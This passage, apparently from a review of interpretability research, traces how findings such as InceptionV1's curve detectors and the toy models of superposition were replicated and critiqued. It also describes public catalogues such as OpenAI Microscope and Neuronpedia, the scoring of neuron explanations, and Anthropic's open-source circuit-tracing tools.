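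Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other shapes whose true positions they knew. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 99% for an ideal method and about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. The comparison favors the new method because a feature with only one direction cannot reproduce a whole circle. The experiment was meant to show that ordinary autoencoders will describe such shapes badly if the network uses them.

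They applied the method to InceptionV1 and concluded that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold. On this account, the ten neurons are like markers around a dial, and Gorton's extra features are markers between them. The layer also represented the curves that fell in the gaps between neurons. The finding supports the thread's claim that this layer encodes curves at different angles, but it weakens another claim in *Zoom In*, that the basic unit is a single direction.

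Cammarata, who led the original curve research, co-wrote the new paper, so the revision comes partly from one of the original investigators. It is too early to treat the paper's findings as settled, because the researchers describe their model of activations as a hypothesis and ran their main comparison of how compactly the methods describe real activations on DINOv3, a different vision model. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Gorton rebuilt the handwritten circuit, so the thread's explanation of how the network builds its curve neurons still rests mainly on the original team's own tests.

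### Do the same features form in other networks?

Universality is a separate claim, because the curve detectors could exist in InceptionV1 and nowhere else. Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They explained that stronger evidence would establish what each neuron detects, then show that the networks build the matching neurons with similar weights. Correlated activations are not enough, because two neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things, such as fur and a dog's body.

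The thread examined these networks:

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | High- and low-frequency groups in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Found | Found | Found |
| AlexNet | Found | Found | Found |
| VGG19 | Found | Found | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | Found | Found | Found |
| InceptionV3 | Not shown separately | Found | Found |
| InceptionV4 | Not shown separately | Found | Not reported |
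| AlexNet trained on Places | Not shown separately | Possible examples | Not reported |

The evidence is stronger for high-low frequency detectors than for curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives their position in four networks, where they appear between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also show the same arrangement as in InceptionV1, with high frequencies exciting one side and low frequencies the other. This partly meets the test that Olah and colleagues had proposed, although the article's synthetic tuning curves are for InceptionV1. The planned article comparing curve detectors across models never appeared.

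The team found curve detectors in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, as well as on ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. This suggests that training data may matter less than one might expect, though both collections consist of natural images and the networks in the table all learned to classify them. The group that made the original claim also ran these replications on other models, and the results support universality for a few simple features in image classifiers.

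The broader claim about models and tasks has much less support. Olah and colleagues suggested that researchers might be able to use a "periodic table of visual features" across models, but said further work was needed to show whether the low-level features were typical or exceptional. They also suggested looking for such features in animals, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a good candidate. Olah had already noticed that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack features with recognisable meanings, which was a possible counterexample.

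## Comments and replications printed beside the paper

Gorton's check of the curve detectors appeared in a separate paper three years after the thread ended. Outside researchers can also test a result before or soon after it comes out and publish their reports alongside it. Distill tried this in 2019, a year before it planned similar commentary for the circuits thread.

### The 2019 discussion

The paper under discussion was about adversarial examples, images altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these alterations often work because classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right label but that people can't see. In their main experiment, they would, for example, alter a photograph of a dog until a classifier identified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new classifier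 on these images, nearly all of which would look mislabelled to a person. It still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained something useful for recognising real cats.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) brought together six comments on the original paper and its authors' answers. Olah and Schubert ran the discussion for Distill, which hoped that an organised forum would encourage researchers to spend time on other people's work. Some of the commenters were already investigating the paper's result, and the editors approached other experts. Some commenters spent weeks on experiments, and some changed their minds more than once. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each re-implemented the main experiment and got it to work. The original authors had helped by releasing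 their code, models and data.

Once the experiment was confirmed, researchers argued about what it meant. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the classifier's 88% accuracy in the version of the experiment that assigned new labels at random. He found no evidence of this in a second version, which gave every image of one class the same wrong label. The original authors replied that they had designed the second version with this problem in mind. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible dog features will learn the wrong answer and fail on ordinary photographs.

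Nakkiran (2019) objected to the paper's title. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, he constructed adversarial examples that taught a new classifier nothing useful about real images, and concluded that some adversarial examples are simply faults in a particular classifier. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that they had never meant to rule out bugs, and promised to make this explicit in the paper. They also added Nakkiran's data to one of their graphs, where it fitted the existing trend that examples which fool fewer other classifiers also teach a new classifier less.

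The exchange therefore didn't overturn the experimental results, but it narrowed the claim from "not bugs" to "not only bugs". Readers could follow the change because every comment had a reply. The format also depended on having editors who hadn't written the paper choose the commenters.

### Who re-implemented the toy models

The Transformer Circuits Thread had no such editors. Anthropic set it up as a separate website because Distill was on hiatus, following the example of David Ha, a researcher who had created websites for individual research projects. Olah, who had run the 2019 discussion as an editor, was now an author.

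The thread's best-documented use of outside comments is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always active, the network kept only as many as it had dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more by giving them overlapping directions, which caused some interference.

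The authors modelled their comments section on the two Distill experiments. They invited researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. Of the ten comments on the page, one is by two of the paper's own authors, and six report re-implementations:

| Commenters | What they re-implemented | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All plots for the basic result and for the abrupt changes in how a network stores a feature; one plot on geometry | The changes look different with other activation functions |
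| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | Basic result and abrupt changes | An exact solution for the smallest network |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Plots similar to those for the basic result, the geometry and sudden jumps during training | – |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some graphs of the basic result; plots on geometry and training from very small models | – |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Several results, not listed | A way to train toy models with no polysemantic neurons |
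| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Basic result; superposition in networks where individual neurons matter | Replication of most of a follow-up paper |

The outside researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, according to a note on the page. Anthropic's published notebook reproduces only some of the diagrams, because the team had to rewrite its code to run outside the company's systems. In their reply to Wu and Mossing, the authors said some of the findings had surprised them and that the replication made a quirk or bug in their code less likely.

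The six re-implementations were not equally independent. Schiefer had co-written the original paper, and commenters who had seen a draft knew what their plots should look like, so they may have searched for bugs only when a plot looked wrong. The commenters also concentrated on the same results. Five of the six reports name the basic result, but none mentions re-implementing the evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples or the experiment in which a network computes absolute values while its features are in superposition. That experiment supports one of the paper's more ambitious claims, that networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

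### Corrections, additions and a prediction

McGrath came closest to correcting the paper. The authors had calculated the expected error for particular choices of weights in a network with two features and one dimension. McGrath solved the problem for all possible weights and found an arrangement they had missed, in which both weights are about 1/√2. The network then outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features, so the output doesn't distinguish them. He called this the "confused feature" regime. It appeared when both features were important and often active. The authors replied that they had not realised this could happen with uncorrelated features.

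McGrath's solution leaves out the constant b, and in at least one case the confused arrangement does better only because of this omission. Suppose that both features are always active, equally important and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The confused arrangement, which outputs their average, has an expected squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for a network that keeps one feature and outputs zero for the other. With a constant, the second network can output ½ for the missing feature, which lowers its error to 1/12 as well.

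Another comment explained a pattern that the authors had observed but not derived. They had measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself with the formula Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is that direction scaled to length one. When the network packed its features efficiently, these fractions seemed to add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that if the directions are well spread out, the measure roughly equals the leverage score, a standard quantity in matrix approximation. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is normally the number of dimensions.

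Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture tried to reverse superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from known features, and it learned features almost identical to the real ones. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later had more success with the same approach. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others had to re-implement the toy result before they could build on it. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provided a re-implementation with public code, and mentioned further replications by Bricken and Adam Shai.

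The comment most relevant to how researchers settle disagreements concerns a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that networks represent features as directions, but Martin Wattenberg, a co-author, and other colleagues later found evidence against this. A small nonlinear network could recover the state of the board from the Othello model's activations, but a linear probe, which can only detect directions, could not. Olah suggested that the model might still use directions, but for a different set of features.

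Neel Nanda, then an external researcher, had the same idea independently and tested it. The model plays both sides, and he found that it represents each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. A linear probe could read the board in those terms. When he changed the activations along the directions he had found, the model made moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda considered this good evidence because Olah's prediction had gone against the evidence available at the time and could have failed. The result covers only one model of one game, and the comments section includes nothing from anyone who still doubted the general hypothesis.

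### Changes to the paper

The authors credited Sachan and McGrath with improving their understanding of the abrupt changes. They said that the paper included some of these insights and omitted others, but did not say which passages were affected. McGrath's extra solution is in his comment. After publication, the authors added a section on earlier research that readers had pointed out, and mentioned Sharkey's results in their discussion of related work. They replied only to the first three comments, whereas in 2019 every comment received a reply.

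The authors kept adding comments to *Toy Models of Superposition* after it was published. Hobbhahn's comment covers much of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which came out almost four months after the original paper and extended the toy models to networks that overfit their training data. Redwood published its fuller analysis separately, and the authors linked to it under Sachan's comment. Readers of the original paper can therefore find later work that might otherwise be scattered across blogs and preprint servers, but only if the authors decide to include it.

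### When outsiders cannot load the model

A typical network in the 2022 paper had 20 features and five dimensions, and so 100 weights and 20 constants. Almost anyone with programming experience could train one. By March 2025 Anthropic was publishing attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights outsiders did not have. Replications of that work appeared in a separate report on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, with contributors from five organisations including Anthropic. McGrath and Nanda, outside researchers who had also commented on the 2022 paper, wrote the report's overview of interpretability methods with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey.

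Anthropic used invited comments again in July 2026, for a paper on a much larger private model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use in reasoning. They found these with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the model's chance of producing each word now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They called the set the J-space and compared it to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

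The comments are in a separate document, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory behind the paper. Four others study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. The last commenter, Nanda, now leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

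Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds while Anthropic was still revising it. In their first draft, they objected that Anthropic had not shown that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts, and that its estimate of about 25 active concepts was far above the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. In further analyses, Anthropic found that when the evidence in a prompt was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. It also found that the 25 concepts formed about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache left their original objections in place and added the new findings below them in a different typeface. Readers can therefore see what the commenters asked for and what Anthropic provided, which the acknowledgements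 in the 2022 paper don't show.

Nanda reported replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The measurements on Sonnet 4.5 still come from Anthropic's own work. Others can try the method with little data, since Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) seemed to be enough for it to work well.

He believed the model stores intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the new lens finds them better than an older method does. He was less sure of the detailed claims about the J-space, some of which he thought might have other explanations or might not apply to other models. He took no strong position on the comparison with the brain. But he wrote that he had already suspected a working memory like this existed and so needed little persuading. Goh and Nakkiran had started out as sceptics, which made their successful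 replications in 2019 more convincing.

Invited commenters can be critical, as Dehaene and Naccache were, but the authors still decide whose criticism appears with the paper. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an outside critique in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, argued that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness and that none of the paper's experiments or controls dealt with this basic problem. Gurnee and colleagues had said they took no position on subjective experience, which answers part of the charge, but Anthropic's commentary document contains neither the objection nor a reply to it. The critic also complained that the paper was too large for an outsider to assess quickly. Dehaene and Naccache had begun discussing it with Anthropic at the end of May, about five weeks before it came out.

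## OpenAI Microscope and Neuronpedia: public catalogues of features

Invited commenters test a paper's main results, which can take weeks. A reader who doubts only the label on one neuron can check it faster by looking at the neuron. In April 2020, a month after the Circuits thread began, OpenAI opened Microscope, a website that let readers do this for several vision models.

### A link for every neuron

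InfoQ (2020) reported that, for each model, the site showed images generated to activate a neuron, photographs that activated it strongly, and plots of its response to families of synthetic images. These correspond to three of the tests used on curve detectors in the thread.

Anyone could already generate these images, because the models and OpenAI's visualisation software, Lucid, were public, but the work was slow. In its announcement, *Microscope*, the OpenAI team estimated that visualising networks systematically could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors. Making the images in advance cut the time to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds, and the team said this speed had been essential for discovering unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. The collection contained millions of images, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope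 to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, and others could reuse them under a Creative Commons licence.

Every neuron also had its own web address, which identified both the neuron and the model version. OpenAI joked about having to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 a colleague meant, and a link made that clear. The addresses gave Gorton and others a fixed original to compare with the PyTorch copy of the model, though they would not have prevented the problem she later found in that copy.

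OpenAI called the networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in detail. The announcement puts their number at eight in its first paragraph and nine further down. They included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2. OpenAI chose the models and planned to add others in the following months, but did not commit in the announcement to keeping the site running for any length of time. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.

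The six people credited with Microscope also wrote the thread's first articles, so the team that made the claims also built the tool for inspecting them. The announcement describes images and links, but no place for readers to record what they thought a neuron detected. Readers who disagreed with a label had to say so elsewhere, such as in the thread's Slack channel.

### Labelling neurons as a game

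Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, beginning with the neurons of GPT-2 small. The site showed readers the evidence and also collected their interpretations. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) credits OpenAI's Superalignment team for data and code, Neel Nanda's Neuroscope for further data, and the researcher William Saunders for informal advice.

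The site began as a reference work and soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and a shop. Players read snippets of text in which a neuron was active, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote their own. An AI model scored each new explanation, which cost about $0.24. Lin initially paid for this himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later to ten.

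Some early players worried that seeing other people's answers would bias their own. Lin showed the answers to avoid near-duplicates. If some players voted for "banana" and others for "bananas", a worse explanation such as "cherry" might win.

Polysemantic neurons caused a different problem because they have several meanings. A player could join the meanings with "or", but that became unwieldy for a neuron with four or five. Separate explanations were easier to read, but two of them might each describe part of what the neuron does, so players needed a way to vote for more than one. Lin left the question open.

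By the end of the game, players had submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reported that half scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons of this kind, so even if every explanation had been for a different neuron, players would have covered just over a quarter of them.

### How an explanation gets its score

The scoring method came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023. GPT-4 first writes an explanation of a neuron from examples of text and the neuron's activation on each token. The scoring then has three steps:

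1. A model reads the explanation and a passage of text, without seeing the neuron's true activations.
2. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

Take an invented neuron that responds strongly to cats and weakly to other pets, and a passage of five tokens:

| | My | sleepy | cat | ignored | Rex |
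|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from A, "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from B, "how a cat feels and behaves" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If pᵢ is the prediction for a token, aᵢ is the true activation, and p̄ and ā are their averages over the passage, the correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²].

A value of 1 means the predictions and activations rise and fall together perfectly, and a value near 0 means they have little linear relationship. The formula gives 60/√(80 × 48), or 0.97, for explanation A and 10/√(30 × 48), or 0.26, for explanation B.

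A should score higher than B, but 0.97 is high for an explanation that misses the dog. The dog hardly affects the score because the neuron responds to it so weakly. Correlation also ignores scale, so A would have received the same score if the model had predicted 1 for "cat" instead of 10.

OpenAI ran the method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, roughly one neuron in 300, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Explanations from more capable models also scored higher on average.

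A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, or the scoring model may have misapplied a good one. The neuron may also have no good short explanation, because it has many meanings or represents something people have no word for.

### What a high score can hide

OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Even a high score therefore leaves out weaker activations, and it depends on GPT-4 applying the explanation correctly.

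Neuronpedia's game showed that the scoring model often gave too little weight to context. If the snippets that most activate a neuron contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "a cat with a colour before it". The model often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'", although this explanation wrongly predicts activity when no colour comes before "cat".

Even if the scoring model applies both explanations perfectly, badly chosen test passages can hide the difference between them. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 8 on "cat" in "a white cat sat down" and 0 on the other words. Both explanations lead to a prediction of 10 on "cat" and 0 elsewhere, so both score 1. If the test also includes "my own cat sat down", where the neuron's activation is 0 throughout, the colour explanation still scores 1 over the ten words, but "the word 'cat'" falls to 0.67 because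 it wrongly predicts activation on the second "cat".

An explanation's score can also mislead when a neuron responds to several concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, each activating it because of a different concept, and tries to explain each group separately. An explanation of only the largest group could still score well if most of the test passages came from that group, and a reader who saw only the score would not know about the others.

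Another weakness appears when several features have the same explanation. Neuronpedia's page for *oai_token-act-pair*, the site's version of OpenAI's method, shows three features in one layer of the model gpt-oss-20b whose explanations all amount to "the marker at the start of a text". Each explanation may be accurate, but if the features have different functions, the explanations omit what distinguishes them, and scoring one feature at a time will not reveal the omission.

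The correlation also measures only what activates a neuron, so it isn't enough to support a circuit claim, which requires evidence of how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

In Lin's comparison, half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, but that doesn't establish that half were more accurate. Players may have noticed patterns that GPT-4 missed, or they may have learned what sort of wording earned high scores, which the leaderboards gave them a reason to do. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, which gives some support to the first possibility.

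### From neurons to learned features

Lin ended the game in early 2024 because he thought it served only one part of one research question and that the site could help more researchers in another way. Neuronpedia then became a place to publish and examine learned features, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, who had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia's new site gave each feature a dashboard, a page showing the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Anthropic had published the original design with its own autoencoders, Callum McDougall reproduced it in a program called SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia built on his version. This made a display from Anthropic's own paper available for other people's models.

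Users could also type in their own text to see whether it activated a feature. *Announcing Neuronpedia* called this a crucial part of validating a researcher's understanding, because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. In the cat example, anyone could have found the mistake by trying "my own cat sat down", without paying for a score. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first automatic explanations, which the team admitted were "not currently amazing".

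The change also altered how people divided the work. Players of the game had worked through one model neuron by neuron. Now a researcher or company trains an autoencoder on one or more layers of a model and contributes all its features at once, and Neuronpedia produces the dashboards and explanations. Neuronpedia's home page lists contributions from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Alibaba, Apollo Research and Fudan University, and from individuals such as Bloom, David Chanin and Andy Arditi. Nobody assigns layers to contributors, so coverage depends on which models they care about and have the resources to work on, although the team has also polled users about which models to add.

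A reference to a feature has to be more specific than a reference to a neuron, because it must also name the autoencoder the feature belongs to. Feature 496 of GPT-2 small, for instance, belongs to 9-res-jb, an autoencoder that Bloom trained on the model's activations at layer 9. Another autoencoder trained on the same layer may have a feature 496 with an unrelated meaning. A link that names the model, the autoencoder and the feature number prevents this confusion, much as Microscope's links prevented confusion between versions of InceptionV1.

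On 31 March 2025, Lin released the site's code and data. Until then, every new collaboration had needed time from Neuronpedia's engineers. Researchers could now add functions themselves, run a private copy, or export their results for other copies to import. The data took up more than four terabytes and covered 11 models, over 60 million features, neurons and similar objects, and more than 50 million explanations. The 10,000 explanations from the game would make up 0.02% of that total, so AI models almost certainly wrote nearly all the rest.

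Lin said the biggest risk was that the code was too poorly documented or organised for others to use, and he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term. Some people have at least copied the code, as ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 98 forks (separate copies that people can modify). Having a public copy also means that someone else could restore the data and code if Neuronpedia closed, a protection that Microscope's announcement did not promise. The old links would work only if that person also took over the web address.

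Since then the site has added an interface for attribution graphs and pages for other parts of a network. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced more than 36,000 pages for attention heads in 37 models, each with an address made up of the model, layer and head number. It also listed 14 recently added autoencoders, all with automatic explanations.

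### Cheaper scores

OpenAI's scoring method would be expensive for a catalogue of this size. Scoring 50 million explanations at the game's price of $0.24 each would cost $12 million. Prices have changed since 2023, but in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) still described scoring as even more expensive than writing explanations with a leading model.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, introduced five techniques for scoring explanations that use less compute than earlier methods. In detection scoring, a model reads the explanation and decides whether a whole passage should activate the feature. This takes one yes-or-no answer per passage instead of a prediction for every token, but an explanation can score well by giving the right topic even if it misses the exact word responsible. Fuzzing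 addresses this by marking words in the passage and asking the model whether those words activate the feature. Another method tests whether the explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts, and a fourth tests whether it helps a search program find them.

In intervention scoring, the remaining method, researchers change the feature's activation and test whether an explanation describes the effect on the model's output. They found that this could explain some features that existing methods missed. For example, a feature might have no obvious pattern in the texts that activate it but reliably make the model more likely to produce a certain kind of word. This method is the most relevant of the five to circuit research, because a connection in a circuit is a claim about effects.

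Detection and fuzzing scores measure different things. An explanation that scores well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably describes the context, while one with the reverse pattern probably describes the word. A site that ranked them by a single number would hide which part each explanation described correctly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* also recommends writing explanations that hold across a broader set of activating texts, which addresses the reliance on the strongest examples.

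In May 2026, Lin and Chanin tried a different way of describing a sparse autoencoder's features. They used natural language autoencoders, pairs of models developed at Anthropic in which a verbaliser translates activations into text and a reconstructor translates the text back into activations. They found that the verbaliser sometimes gave reasonable descriptions of the features even though the pair was designed for a language model's own activations, but they did not know why.

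They then used the two models to score existing explanations in three ways:

| Method | What it compares | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor | The feature's direction with the activations reconstructed from its explanation | Works poorly |
| Verbaliser | The explanation with the verbaliser's description of the feature | Works okay |
| Verbaliser, last paragraph | The explanation with the last paragraph of that description | Slightly better, but "extremely hacky" |

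The two methods that worked better measure whether two texts have similar meanings. A high score therefore shows that two explainers agree, but both could be wrong in the same way. Lin and Chanin warned that these autoencoders can confabulate, and told readers to take the whole experiment with a "massive block of salt". The scores may still help identify disagreements that a person should look at.

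### Two explanations for one feature

Such disagreements are easy to find. One example is feature 26339 in an autoencoder for layer 11 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On its Neuronpedia page, the explanation from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is "the", while the one from OpenAI's o4-mini describes technical terms in patents for mechanical parts, such as "shaft" and "sleeve member".

The page lists the feature as active on 0.067% of tokens, or about one in 1,500, a figure that neither explanation includes. "The" makes up several of every hundred words in ordinary English, so the first explanation is far too broad. It might be partly right, since patents are full of phrases like "the shaft" and the feature could respond to "the" in that setting. A user could test this by comparing the feature's activity on a patent and a cookery book, then removing each "the" from the patent.

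Neuronpedia's page for feature 9486 of the same autoencoder lists the two models' explanations as "news articles" and numerical tokens such as dates, ages and percentages. News stories contain many numbers, so the same examples could fit either explanation. Testing the feature on a recipe full of quantities, or on a news report without numbers, would help to distinguish between them.

Some of these conflicts come from the explainers' instructions. The two explanations of feature 26339 come from different methods as well as different models. In a third method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the explaining model is given 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. A model given the output tokens may describe the feature's effect, while one given only the input text has to describe what activates the feature. Lin and Chanin called many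 of these choices "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt and the data shown to the model.

Two models can also produce different explanations of a feature when they use the same method. For feature 19238 of an autoencoder for gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini describes percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 describes fixed-rate securities and calculations of their yield or price. Both explanations appear beside the same text fragment about a stock that pays a percentage. A sentence about 20% of pupils might activate the feature if the first explanation is right, but shouldn't if the second is.

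Neuronpedia leaves both conflicting explanations on the page and labels each with the model and method that produced it, and sometimes with the account that requested it. Users can generate another explanation with a different model. According to its privacy terms, Neuronpedia also lets people vote on explanations and add their own, and may credit contributors by username. The page for feature 26339 has a space for comments, but nobody has used it.

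Showing several explanations is better than showing only the newest, because readers can see that the meaning is uncertain and how each explanation was made. But none of the pages shows which explanation is better supported. Scores could help, but both explanations of feature 496 in GPT-2 small are marked "No Scores" on Neuronpedia. An account called @bot requested one of those explanations. Users who notice a conflict have to investigate it themselves, and anyone who uses the labels in bulk may never see the page.

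A label can also change after a researcher relies on it. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels, produced with a new explainer, for many features of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders. The feature numbers still identified the same features, but someone who had copied an old label might find a different one on the page. Researchers who cite a feature should therefore record its label, the model that wrote the label and the date, as well as the link.

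### Neurons again

Catalogues moved from neurons to learned features because many neurons seemed to have several meanings. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had contributed to Microscope and led the work on curve detectors, challenged that reasoning in an essay on 15 October 2026. One of his examples, a neuron much like 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

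Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, where he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons while at OpenAI in 2023. With newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. A looser standard might explain some of it, because a neuron can have one main meaning without having an explanation that accurately predicts its activations.

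He estimated a still higher share with one main job, about 90%, for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but this time he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was valuable but warned against comparing 1.7% and 90% directly. Nanda's doubt, reported by the Hindustan Times, was that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything, including what it does in combination with others.

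If Cammarata is right, some neurons scored low in 2023 because their explanations were poor, not because the neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, and catalogues of neurons are worth re-examining.

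## The open-source circuit-tracing tools of 2025 and the Dallas–Austin replication

Neuronpedia's catalogue shows what activates each feature, but to identify a circuit, researchers also need to know how the features connect. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic traces these connections for a single prompt. By August, two other organisations had written their own versions of the method, and anyone with a web browser could apply it to a small public model.

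### Replacing part of the model

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, processes the information at each token. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of their connections is hard to read.

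A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for the MLP. Instead of reproducing a layer's activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, it takes in what enters the MLP and predicts what comes out. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

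aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over all layers k up to and including l.

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l. The matrix Eₖ determines what the features read, and Dₖₗ determines what they write. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

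The researchers then replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions. This produces a rough copy of the model, because small errors build up from layer to layer. Anthropic tested such copies of an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy with the largest cross-layer transcoder chose the same next token as the original half the time.

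To study one prompt more closely, the team adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. It also fixes the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factor (how much the model rescales its activations) at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. With these changes, the copy's output matches the original's exactly. The match isn't evidence that the transcoder found the right features, because the correction would produce one even with a bad transcoder.

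Fixing these values leaves only multiplication and addition between one feature and the next, so researchers can calculate each feature's direct effect. But they can then see only what information attention moved, not why. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the resulting graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the word mattered mainly by changing the attention patterns.

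### The arithmetic of an attribution graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ dₛₗᵀJₗeₜ.

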